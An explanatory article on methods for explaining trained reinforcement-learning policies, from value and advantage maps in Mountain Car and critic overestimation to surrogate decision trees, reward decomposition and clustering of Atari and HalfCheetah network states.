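# Explaining trained reinforcement-learning policies: value maps, extracted rules and formulas, sensitivities and Koopman models

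## What a trained policy is and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step the agent receives the state s, a description of its situation such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action a. The environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a real machine, then moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the reward r. The policy π is the rule that maps states to actions. It can be deterministic, giving one action per state, a = π(s), or stochastic, giving each action a probability that depends on the state, π(a|s).

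In most current work the policy is a neural network. Anyone who has the network can compute its action in any state, but the computation uses thousands or millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own. Explaining a trained policy means providing something smaller, such as a picture, a decision tree, a formula or a linear equation of motion, that helps a person understand or predict part of what the policy does.

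### Returns, values and advantages

A move in a game may pay off only many steps later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from time t onward, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Three functions describe the expected return. E stands for the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

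- The value function, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], is the expected return from state s when the agent follows the policy.
- The Q-function, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), tells how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average choice in that state.

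A corridor has two cells and a goal beyond cell 2. "Right" moves one cell towards the goal and "left" moves one cell back, except in cell 1, where "left" changes nothing. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Under the policy "always right", V(2) = 10 and V(1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. A single step left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, so Q(2, left) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the advantage of that step is 8.1 − 10 = −1.9. If the policy instead chooses left or right with equal probability in each cell, V(2) drops to 7.91 and V(1) to 6.47, and the advantage of "right" in cell 2 is 10 − 7.91 = 2.09. The values change even though the corridor is the same, because a state's value depends on the policy, so a value map describes the states under one particular policy.

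Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a large problem, so training algorithms estimate them with a network called the critic. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the network outputs one Q-value per action, and the policy takes the action with the largest Q-value. Other algorithms, such as A3C, train a policy and a value function jointly, and after training the policy can run without the value function.

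### Three objects to explain

Once training is over, the policy and its environment form a closed loop. If the environment moves according to s′ = f(s, a), then putting the policy in place of a gives

s′ = f(s, π(s)),

a system that runs by itself, each action changing the next observation. (Where chance plays a part, f gives probabilities of next states.)

A one-dimensional machine shows what this adds. Let s be its deviation from a set point, growing by 20% per step if left alone, so that s′ = 1.2 s + a. Let each step cost s², with γ = 0.9, and let the policy be π(s) = −0.21 s. Three different statements about this controller are then true:

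- the action is −0.21 s, a push against the deviation;
- the value is V(s) ≈ −8.5 s², so large deviations are expensive in either direction;
- the motion is s′ = 1.2 s − 0.21 s = 0.99 s, so the deviation dies away by 1% per step.

The first line alone is not enough to tell whether the machine settles. If the deviation grew by 30% per step without control, the same policy would give s′ = 1.09 s, and the deviation would keep growing.

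Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, similarly distinguish behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and criticise earlier work for often being unclear about which it was explaining. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that show the direction and distance of its destination. At the first junction, the left and right routes are equally long, the sign points right and the car turns right. The direction on the sign therefore explains the turn but does not affect the distance driven. The car does not use the distance on the sign to steer, but an observer can use it to predict how long the trip will be.

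In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same three researchers showed that attributing the output of a value function, or critic, to the features of a state explains the function's prediction, but not how the agent acts or how well it performs. This applies even to a DQN, which chooses its action by comparing Q-values, because a feature that raises every Q-value by the same amount changes the predictions without changing the action.

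### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One approach is to train a policy that a person can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. The policy is then its own explanation, so there is no need to check that the two match. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) note in *From Explainability to Interpretability* that searching directly for a readable policy usually requires expert knowledge at the outset and is often limited to small problems. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training without changing the policy.

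Many post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy or its closed loop. Fitting the surrogate to the network's own outputs is a form of distillation. A distilled decision tree is as readable as one trained directly, but it describes the network and can do so inaccurately.

A second distinction is between local explanations, which concern one decision, and global ones, which concern the whole policy. Beechey et al. give a local example with two versions of their car, both of which turn right at the junction. Version A turns at random unless it can read the direction, and version B turns at random unless it can read either the direction or the distance. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, credits each feature with the average change in output from revealing it, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed. With nothing revealed, both versions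 turn right with probability 0.5. In version A, revealing the direction always raises this to 1, so the direction gets the full credit of 0.5. In version B, whichever feature is revealed first raises it to 1, so each gets 0.25. The explanations differ even though the action is the same, because even a local explanation depends on what the policy would do in other circumstances.

Li and colleagues argue that such local scores, however many one collects, do not let a user reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour. It is easy to get local explanations from a global one. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a policy for LunarLander, a simulated craft that must touch down softly between two flags, into a decision tree. The whole tree is a global explanation, and each path through it is a local one. In one state, the craft has a vertical velocity of −0.58 and is rotating at −0.05 (in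 the simulator's units). The tree selects "fire main engine" because the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the rotation is at most 0.02, and the vertical velocity is also at most −0.1.

### No agreed taxonomy

Researchers have sorted these methods in several incompatible ways. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and states that the field has no consensus on a taxonomy. It proposes one based on what a method explains and how. A method can explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The survey counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences.

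*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani and colleagues, 2022) groups explanations by whether they describe the features behind an action, the influence of training and environment, or long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups them by the component they explain, which can be the agent model, reward, state or task. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses four levels: features, states, training data and models.

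Because of this disagreement, someone searching the literature may find the same method under different categories. Saulières's scheme lists VIPER, a 2018 method that copies a policy into a decision tree, as a policy-level surrogate. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), which also extracts rules from policies, uses Milani's categories and lists VIPER under feature importance. Classifying methods by the object they explain (the action map, the expected returns or the motion) avoids most of this confusion, though this classification is no more official than the others.

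### Fidelity, performance and readability

A surrogate can succeed or fail in three separate respects. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original on a stated set of states S. For discrete actions, Qian and colleagues use the share of states in which the surrogate π̂ picks the same action as π:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)], summed over the states s in S,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the actions agree and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use an error such as the mean squared difference. Performance is how well the surrogate does the task when it takes over the controls; they measure it as the surrogate's undiscounted return divided by the original's, and want a ratio near 1. Readability is whether a person can follow the surrogate and say what it will do.

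High fidelity does not guarantee good performance. Suppose a copy of the controller above has a gain of −0.19 instead of −0.21. At s = 1 the two actions differ by only 0.02. But the copy's closed loop is s′ = 1.01 s, so after a hundred steps the deviation grows to 2.7 times its starting size, whereas the original controller would shrink it to 0.37 times. In larger problems, small copying errors also carry the surrogate into states it was not trained on.

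Qian and colleagues distilled a DQN policy for LunarLander into a decision tree and a logistic regression. The regression scores each action by a weighted sum of the state variables.

| Surrogate of the DQN policy | Same action as the policy | Share of the policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% of states | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% of states | 198.4% |

They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is sensible for someone who wants to use the surrogate as a controller, but doubtful for someone who wants to understand the network, because a copy that gets twice the return of its original is behaving differently from it. Both surrogates fail if the ratio of returns should be near 1. Fidelity can also mislead. One of their policies for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree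 with a single leaf matches it perfectly but explains almost nothing.

"Fidelity" has another meaning for methods that mark important features or moments. Researchers measure it by disturbing the parts marked as critical and seeing how far the agent's performance falls, as Cheng and colleagues describe.

Readability is the hardest of the three to measure, and most papers measure something easier instead. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters, but a small model can still be unreadable. The Ms. Pac-Man trees in *ReShap* split on conditions such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", where feature 13 is an output of an image-processing network and has no known meaning. Another risk is judging readability on one model and fidelity or return on another. Qian and colleagues print their trees pruned to depth three so that people can read them, but report fidelity and return for the full trees.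 The direct test is to ask people, but Saulières found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers.

### What each method needs

The choice of method often comes down to what the investigator has in hand.

| Family | Object explained | Minimum access | Use of a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value maps | Expected returns | The critic, and states to evaluate | Checking predicted returns against actual ones |
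| Trees and formulas | Action map | The policy's actions in a set of states | Measuring the surrogate's own return |
| Sensitivities and saliency maps | Action map near one state | Gradients, or the policy's output on altered inputs | Testing whether the marked inputs matter in play |
| Koopman models | Motion of the closed loop | Recorded trajectories | Trying starting points absent from the recordings |

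Individual methods can require more than their family's minimum. VIPER uses Q-values as well as actions, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe it as limited to policies based on Q-values. Their own method works for continuous actions without a critic, but it has to query the policy in states it generates, so a log file alone would not be enough. It groups the visited states into clusters, adds random noise to the cluster centres and records the policy's action at each new point. An investigator who has a simulator but no critic can still estimate V by running many episodes from a state and averaging the returns.

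Recorded trajectories are the easiest requirement to meet, but they limit explanations the most. Cheng and colleagues point out that explanations based on them depend on the quality of the recordings and reveal little about states that were never recorded. Those may well be the states in which the policy fails.

### Who wants explanations

Developers want explanations for debugging. A policy with a good average return may still fail in some part of its state space, and an explanation can help find that part. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used their extracted rules to improve the original policy.

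Engineers and regulators want to verify how a policy behaves. If a decision tree is small enough, they can prove formally that it never takes a given action in a given region. This proof covers only the tree, so a guarantee about the deployed policy requires them either to bound the difference between the tree and the network or to deploy the tree instead. The EU's AI Act has a weaker requirement, that the instructions for high-risk systems describe any technical features that help explain their output.

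Scientists also want to explain a policy to learn about the system it controls. Researchers now train policies on physical systems as complicated as the plasma in a fusion reactor, and a policy that controls such a system well must in some way exploit how it responds. A short formula for the policy, or a linear model of the closed loop, could express what the policy exploits in a form a physicist can test. A surrogate that only reproduces the policy's actions is of limited use here, because a physicist also needs its terms to correspond to something in the system.

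## Value surfaces of a controller that drives a car up a hill

Mountain Car is a small control problem that researchers have long used to test reinforcement-learning methods. A car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. The state has only two variables, so any function of the state can be plotted in a flat picture.

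In the standard version the position x runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5 and the valley floor near −0.52. The velocity v runs from −0.07 to 0.07. The agent pushes left, coasts or pushes right (a = −1, 0 or 1), and each step changes the state by

v′ = v + 0.001 a − 0.0025 cos(3x), x′ = x + v′.

On the steepest part of the hill, gravity pulls the car back 2.5 times as hard as the engine can push it. If the car starts at rest on the valley floor and the engine always pushes right, it reaches about x = −0.24 and then rolls back. It has to reverse up the left slope first, so that gravity and the engine work together on the way down. The car receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the flag, so arriving sooner gives a higher return.

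### Drawing the maps

Suppose a DQN has learned the task. Its maps take six steps to draw:

1. Lay a grid over position and velocity, say 100 by 100 points.
2. Feed each point to the network, scaled as in training, and record the three Q-values. This gives one surface per action.
3. Take the largest of the three as V(s), because the policy always chooses that action (the "greedy" action).
4. Subtract V(s) from each Q-value to get the advantages. The greedy action has advantage 0, and the others are zero or negative.
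5. Colour each point by its greedy action.
6. Run the policy from a few starting points and draw the paths on top.

For a policy that has learned the task well, the V map shows that distance to the flag is a poor guide to value. A car at rest at x = −1.0 can reach the flag in one run, while a car at rest at x = −0.5 can't, so the first state has a higher value although it is farther away. For a car crossing the valley floor to the right, value rises sharply at a speed of about 0.037, because a slightly slower car needs another swing to make the climb, which adds many time steps.

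The greedy-action map shows the strategy, which over most of the plane is to push in the direction the car is already moving, because that adds energy. The boundary between pushing left and pushing right does not follow v = 0 exactly. At x = −1.0, for example, a car still moving slowly left is already high enough to reach the goal and should push right. Coasting is almost never faster than pushing, so patches of "coast" in a trained network's map are usually places where the actions' Q-values are nearly equal.

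### A choice that the V map hides

With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state N steps from the flag has the value

V = −(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴺ⁻¹) = −100 (1 − 0.99ᴺ).

For N = 100 this is −63.40. An action that delays arrival by two steps has a Q-value of −64.13, so its advantage is −0.73. The loss shrinks further as the flag gets more distant:

| Steps to the flag | V | Loss from two extra steps |
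|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.56 | 1.80 |
| 50 | −39.50 | 1.20 |
| 100 | −63.40 | 0.73 |
| 200 | −86.60 | 0.27 |
| 300 | −95.10 | 0.10 |

On a map with 256 shades between −100 and 0, a difference of 0.73 is less than two shades. The V map would not show the choice even with more shades, because it contains only the value of the action that the policy takes. The advantage map has its own colour scale and shows the difference clearly.

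It is also much easier to get wrong. If the critic's value for action 1, the better action, is too low, at −64.40, the worse action ranks first and the policy takes it. The same error would not be visible on the V map.

The action gap is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, *Increasing the Action Gap*, 2015). It can be tiny. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest, the average gap between actions is about 0.04, while the average state value is about 15. This is partly because many single actions do not matter. In the driving game Enduro, for example, steering left or right matters only when there is an obstacle on the road (*Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain*, 2021).

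An advantage can also understate a mistake, because it measures the loss from making the mistake once and then returning to the policy. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain, where each slice brings a 50% risk of a permanently bad state. If one slice lowers expected return by ε, eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), about twice as much at γ = 0.99. They propose a training rule that widens the gap between the best action's value and the others by treating an action that leaves the state unchanged as if it will be repeated. A network trained this way can choose better actions, but its Q-values for the rejected actions are no longer expected returns in the usual sense, so interpreting an advantage map requires knowing which rule trained the network.

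### Checking the critic by simulation

To check an action's value directly, the investigator puts the simulator in state s, forces action a, lets the policy choose every later action, and adds up the discounted rewards. In Mountain Car, one run gives the exact value if the policy is deterministic. If the simulator or the policy is random, the investigator has to average many runs. For example, if single returns have a standard deviation of 10, 1,000 runs per action leave a standard error of about 0.45 on the difference between two actions, barely enough to detect a gap of 0.73.

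The simulated return has to follow the same rules as the critic's training. Mountain Car simulators often stop after 200 steps, and if the car has not arrived by then, the missing rewards can change the return by up to 13.4. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) handles the same issue in Atari games by clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as in training, and using the critic's own estimate for the rest of any episode ended by a time limit. It measures overestimation as the average Q-value minus the average achieved return, over all state-action pairs in completed episodes.

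An average error like this shows whether the map's values are too high overall, but positive and negative errors can cancel out. To explain the policy, it is better to plot the error at each grid point and to check separately whether the critic ranks the actions correctly.

### Why critics run high

Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The maximum tends to pick actions whose values the critic currently overestimates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculate that if m actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average.

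For the three actions of Mountain Car, the excess is 0.5, already close to the gap of 0.73. The target passes this excess to the previous state, where taking the maximum again adds more. Over 100 steps with such ties and errors, the bias would reach about 31, so a state worth −63 would appear to be worth −32. Real errors are less regular and less independent, but they also bias the values upward.

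van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates rose to extreme levels, and the scores fell as they did. In Pong, by contrast, DQN played optimally despite slightly inflated values. Their fix, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and rates it with an older copy. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

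Value estimates can also reach impossible sizes. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the "deadly triad", in which a neural network learns from its own later estimates, using data from a different policy. Its estimates can then grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) reports tests for this growth in 336 configurations on 57 Atari games. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in size. Plain Q-learning exceeded this bound in 61% of runs. A variant that reduced overestimation, but still took its estimates from the network under training, exceeded it in 33%. Estimates often passed a million and then shrank back to plausible sizes, and none became infinite. The same bound can be used to check estimates in Mountain Car, where any value above 0 or below −100 must be wrong.

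Later algorithms have reduced the bias without removing it. Nagarajan and colleagues measured overestimation by Double DQN in 56 of 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. Their own method trains two Q-functions, each evaluating the actions the other selects. It lowered overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Giving the two Q-functions entirely separate networks reduced the bias further and often turned it into underestimation. The overall score was lower than with shared layers, however, so a more accurate critic does not always come with a better policy.

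Overestimation also occurs with continuous actions. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) compared the critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d. They found that DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time, clearly overestimated values. Their replacement, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. They accepted that this could make the values too low, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats that underestimation as a problem to correct. A reader of a value map therefore needs to know which algorithm produced it to guess whether its values are too high or too low.

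### More than two variables

When the state has more than two variables, a value plot usually varies two and holds the rest fixed. The resulting slice can contain many states that never occur. For example, LunarLander's state includes a flag for each leg that shows whether it is touching the ground. If both flags are set to "touching" in a slice over height and vertical speed, much of the plot shows values for a lander that is high in the air with both legs on the ground. The network still outputs a value for these impossible states, and the plot doesn't mark them.

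Even in Mountain Car, the map includes states the car can't reach. At x = −1.0, the car can't be moving right much faster than 0.04, because it can have rolled down from no farther than the wall at −1.2, but the map still shows values for velocities up to 0.07.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three kinds: those an agent reaches under its own policy, those only other policies would reach, and those no policy can reach. It also shows that an agent can do very badly in states only slightly different from those it usually meets. In the Atari game Amidar, the player earns points by tracing line segments. Filling in one segment at the start cut the agent's reward about tenfold, even though it left the agent at least as close to finishing the level.

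A safer plot for many variables shows only visited states, as coloured dots, or follows the values along a recorded episode. Other methods reduce the network's internal activations to a two-dimensional map. A finer grid is rarely practical. For a simulated bicycle with six variables, Bellemare and colleagues used ten grid points per variable, or a million points in total. Each cell still covered 36 degrees of the angle to the goal, while one time step typically changed that angle by less than 0.18 degrees.

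### Browsing states with PolicyExplainer

PolicyExplainer avoids slices by listing states individually. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built it as an interactive display for people without training in reinforcement learning. Each state appears with its features, its value and a row of boxes coloured by the Q-value of each action. The tool sorts states by "criticality", the best Q-value minus the average over all m actions:

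C(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/m) Σₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose that in the Mountain Car state 100 steps from the flag, coasting adds one step and pushing the wrong way adds two. The criticality C is then about 0.36. But critic errors inflate C because its formula contains a maximum. If three actions are equally good and the errors are uniform between −1 and 1, the average criticality is 0.5, so that state would typically rank above the first state, where the choice matters.

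Users click on actions to ask three kinds of question. For "Why this action?", the tool returns a rule from a decision tree that copies the policy. For "Why not that one?", it finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action and shows both rules. For "When?", it lists the most common conditions for an action. The trees matched the policies in at least 99% of states because Mishra and colleagues fitted them to every state in the display and did not need them to work on new states.

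One example is a robot that can carry two boxes but always delivers them one at a time. According to the Q-values, picking up the second box lowers the expected return only slightly. Under the rules, the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. The rules let a user predict the behaviour, but they don't explain why the estimated return is lower for the more efficient plan.

Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with text explanations from an earlier method. They rated PolicyExplainer significantly higher for ease of understanding, trust and mental effort. These ratings reflect how clear the explanations felt, as the students did not have to predict what the agent would do next. "Why" questions took them 40 seconds on average with PolicyExplainer and 98 with text, though the times are hard to compare because several students gave up on the text. Three HIV researchers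 also tried PolicyExplainer on a policy that recommends drugs and found it easy to use. One suggested replacing Q-values with confidence values.

The tool also needs readable features and a modest number of states. Mishra and colleagues reduced the display to 568 states for the HIV policy, whose state is continuous.

### Critics that do not choose the action

In a DQN, an error in the greedy-action map is also an error in the policy. Many other algorithms train a separate policy network, called the actor. In TD3, for example, the critic guides the actor during training, but only the actor controls the robot, and its action may not be the one with the highest Q-value. For these algorithms, the map of actions should come from the actor.

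In PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms, the critic estimates only V(s), which serves as a baseline, a reference level that makes the training updates less noisy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that on Walker2d this critic fitted its training targets well but was off by about 50% from the true values. It was still very useful, as agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) also reports that such critics fit actual returns poorly. A value map drawn from the critic can therefore be badly wrong even when the policy is good.

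The remedy is to replace the old critic with a new one, fitted to simulated returns after the policy is fixed. The new critic never influenced the policy, so its map shows the returns that the policy's actions lead to, but not how the network computes those actions.

### Splitting the expected return

A single expected return can hide what the agent is trading off. If the reward is a sum of parts, the Q-function splits in the same way:

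Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c.

Mountain Car has only one type of reward. If the reward also penalized fuel use, separate value maps for time and fuel could show where the agent arrives later to save fuel.

The return can also be split by time into the expected reward at each future step, multiplied by that step's discount. In the earlier example, both actions give the same first 100 terms, from −1 to about −0.37. The worse action adds two more terms at the end, −0.366 and −0.362, which make up the whole difference of 0.73.

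Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, split returns by reward type for two kinds of computer-network controller. One picks the quality of each chunk of a streamed video, and is rewarded for high quality and penalized for changes in quality and for stalling. The other sets a sender's data rate, and its reward combines throughput, latency and loss.

In the opening example, the controller picks medium quality for one video stream and high quality for a second with a similar history. LIME, a general method that lists the most influential inputs near a given case, produced almost the same list for both: recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the buffer. The split returns differed, with high quality carrying a large expected penalty for stalling in the first stream but not in the second.

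CrystalBox runs the unchanged controller on recorded network conditions and adds up the discounted rewards of each type. A separate neural network then learns to predict these sums from the state and action. Some replays begin with an exploratory action so that the predictor also learns about choices the controller would not normally make.

Patel and colleagues tested the predictor on held-out recordings. It had a lower error than two methods that sample possible futures, for every reward type in both tasks, and for both chosen and rejected actions. It took under 10 milliseconds per prediction, against 50 to 250 for sampling. When used as an alarm for video trouble, it detected most long stalls and large drops in quality with few false alarms. The sampling methods missed every long stall. They detected more of the large changes in quality, but also raised more false alarms. All these tests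 measure prediction, so they don't show whether operators would make better decisions if they could see the split returns.

The split can also help in choosing the reward. Patel and colleagues looked at cases where a video controller lowered the quality even though conditions seemed good. When the stalling penalty had a weight of 100, it accounted for most of these drops. At weights of 25 and 10, the controller made fewer of them, and stalling was less often the main factor.

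An earlier method by Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) builds the split into a DQN during training, so the parts help to choose the action. That brings the explanation closer to the decision, but it requires changing the agent and does not work for continuous actions. Patel and colleagues tried training their own predictor together with the data-rate controller. Giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictions, probably because the returns the predictor was learning changed with the policy.

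## Maps of the states an Atari network treats as similar

Mountain Car's value surface can be plotted in two dimensions, but a DQN that plays Atari games receives four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A plot that varied only two of those pixels would consist almost entirely of screens that never occur. Comparing whole screens pixel by pixel is not much better, because two screens can look nearly identical and still require different moves. In Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air but loses a life if it surfaces without a rescued diver on board, so whether surfacing is a good move depends on the few pixels that show a diver.

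Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, compared states by what happens inside the network. The last hidden layer of their DQN has 512 units, whose activations form a vector h(s). The output layer turns this vector into Q-values by weighted sums:

Q(s, a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ.

Two states with the same vector h have the same Q-values, however different their screens look, and states with nearby vectors have similar Q-values. States with similar Q-values can still have distant vectors. Breakout has four actions, so its Q-values depend on at most four directions in the 512-dimensional space, and differences along the other 508 don't affect them.

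The researchers ran the trained network and recorded 120,000 states in the order they occurred. They reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variation, and then to two with t-SNE, so that each state became a dot on a map. They coloured the dots by estimated value, by time and by features they had programmed by hand for each game, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level. Clicking on a dot displayed its screen, and arrows on a three-dimensional version showed which states followed which. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor published a longer version under the same title in 2017.

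### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. For each state i, it converts the distances d to all other states into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over the states k other than i.

If there are three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ = 1, their shares are 81%, 18% and 1%. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of close neighbours each state should have, and the algorithm chooses each width σᵢ to match. A state in a crowded region gets a small width and an isolated state a large one. The weight pᵢⱼ for each pair is the average of its shares in the two directions, divided by the number of states.

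The dots on the map have weights too. There, qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance between the two dots. The algorithm moves the dots around to make the two sets of weights agree, by reducing

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs.

Drawing two close neighbours far apart adds a large penalty, because p is large and q is small, while drawing two unrelated states close together adds little. The map is therefore better evidence of which states are neighbours than of how far apart the groups are.

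### Strategies in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball can destroy bricks from above the wall. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging on the left, which differed in the ball's position and direction. The value rose as the tunnel neared completion. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open, then passed through one narrow region of the map into clusters where the ball bounced above or below the bricks.

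Another cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. Its values were as high as those of the open-tunnel clusters. Colouring by time also showed that, with few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball followed a fixed path that hit no bricks.

The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. The estimated value varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but divers did not raise it. The agent never visited the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. Shooting an enemy earns an immediate reward, whereas the reward for divers comes only after a long series of actions.

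In Pacman, the clusters matched the number of pellets left and the agent's location. The agent collected the four bonus pellets in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. States with a visible bonus box, worth 100 points, formed their own cluster but had a low value. Training had clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so the box earned no more reward than an ordinary pellet.

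These descriptions depended heavily on which features the researchers chose and on their inspection of screens. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML called the process largely manual and noted that related states could be spread over several clusters. But the reviewer thought the process could be faster than watching many replays.

### From clusters to a graph of skills

Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated part of this work. They described each state by its two map coordinates and its estimated value, then grouped the states into 20 clusters with a variant of k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Ordinary k-means ignores time, but their variant also used the two states before and the two after each state, so that consecutive states tended to fall into the same cluster.

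Each cluster became a node in a graph, and each move from cluster i to cluster j became a "skill" with a probability Pᵢⱼ, an average duration kᵢⱼ and a reward Rᵢⱼ. This is a semi-Markov model: the next cluster depends only on the current one, but moves can take different lengths of time. Under such a model, the value of cluster i satisfies

v(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ + γ^(kᵢⱼ) v(j)).

In the Breakout graph, one cluster had a single main exit and corresponded to digging the left tunnel. Others had many exits, and their average screens were too blurred to suggest a clear skill.

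Ben Zrihem and colleagues called their study a work in progress. In the 2017 version, Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and several time windows, and chose a model by four measures of fit and simplicity. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better. This test is easy to pass because consecutive frames look alike, so almost any grouping by similarity makes transitions more predictable than a random one. The model's values were also close to the DQN's average value estimates in each cluster. This supports the model as a summary of the DQN's estimates, but those estimates can be too high.

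A more practical test used the graph to detect when an episode was going badly. The researchers built the graph from 100 recorded episodes, then estimated one set of transitions from the best episodes and another from the worst. In 60 new episodes, they "ejected" the agent as soon as its transitions looked more like those of the worst episodes. Average rewards in the episodes without an ejection were higher than the average for all 60 by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. So the graph could pick out episodes that were going badly, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. However, the averages rose because those episodes were left out. No human or other controller took over after an ejection, so the test didn't show whether the warning came early enough to help.

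### Movement phases in simulated robots

Researchers have since applied similar clustering to walking and running, where people already speak of phases such as stance and swing. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated robot with 17 state variables and six motorised joints. They trained a policy with TD3, recorded five runs of 1,000 steps and projected the states to two dimensions with UMAP, another method that tries to preserve neighbourhoods. They then merged nearby states into clusters and chose the number of clusters, between 2 and 20, that made the next cluster most predictable. Their measure was the conditional entropy

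H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

where p(i) is the share of states in cluster i. It is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next one.

The result was ten phases and two strides. In the short stride (phases 0 to 5), the robot is in the air, lands on its front leg, pulls in its rear leg, leans back and takes off again. The long stride continues through phases 6 to 9, in which the robot leans further back, lands on its rear leg or both legs, and jumps again. The two strides separate at phase 5, where 276 of the 546 states led to phase 0 and 244 to phase 6. Each phase is very brief. For example, 610 of the 622 states in phase 1 led to phase 2 at the next time step.

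To explain the actions, Yasui and colleagues fitted a separate additive model to each phase. Each model predicts each motor torque as a constant plus one curve per state variable, and each curve can be plotted. The models explained 61% to 90% of the variance in the torques, with the best fit in phase 5. In that phase, the body's pitching speed contributed more to the torques in states that led to phase 6 than in those that led to phase 0. The researchers inferred that the policy switches between strides according to this speed.

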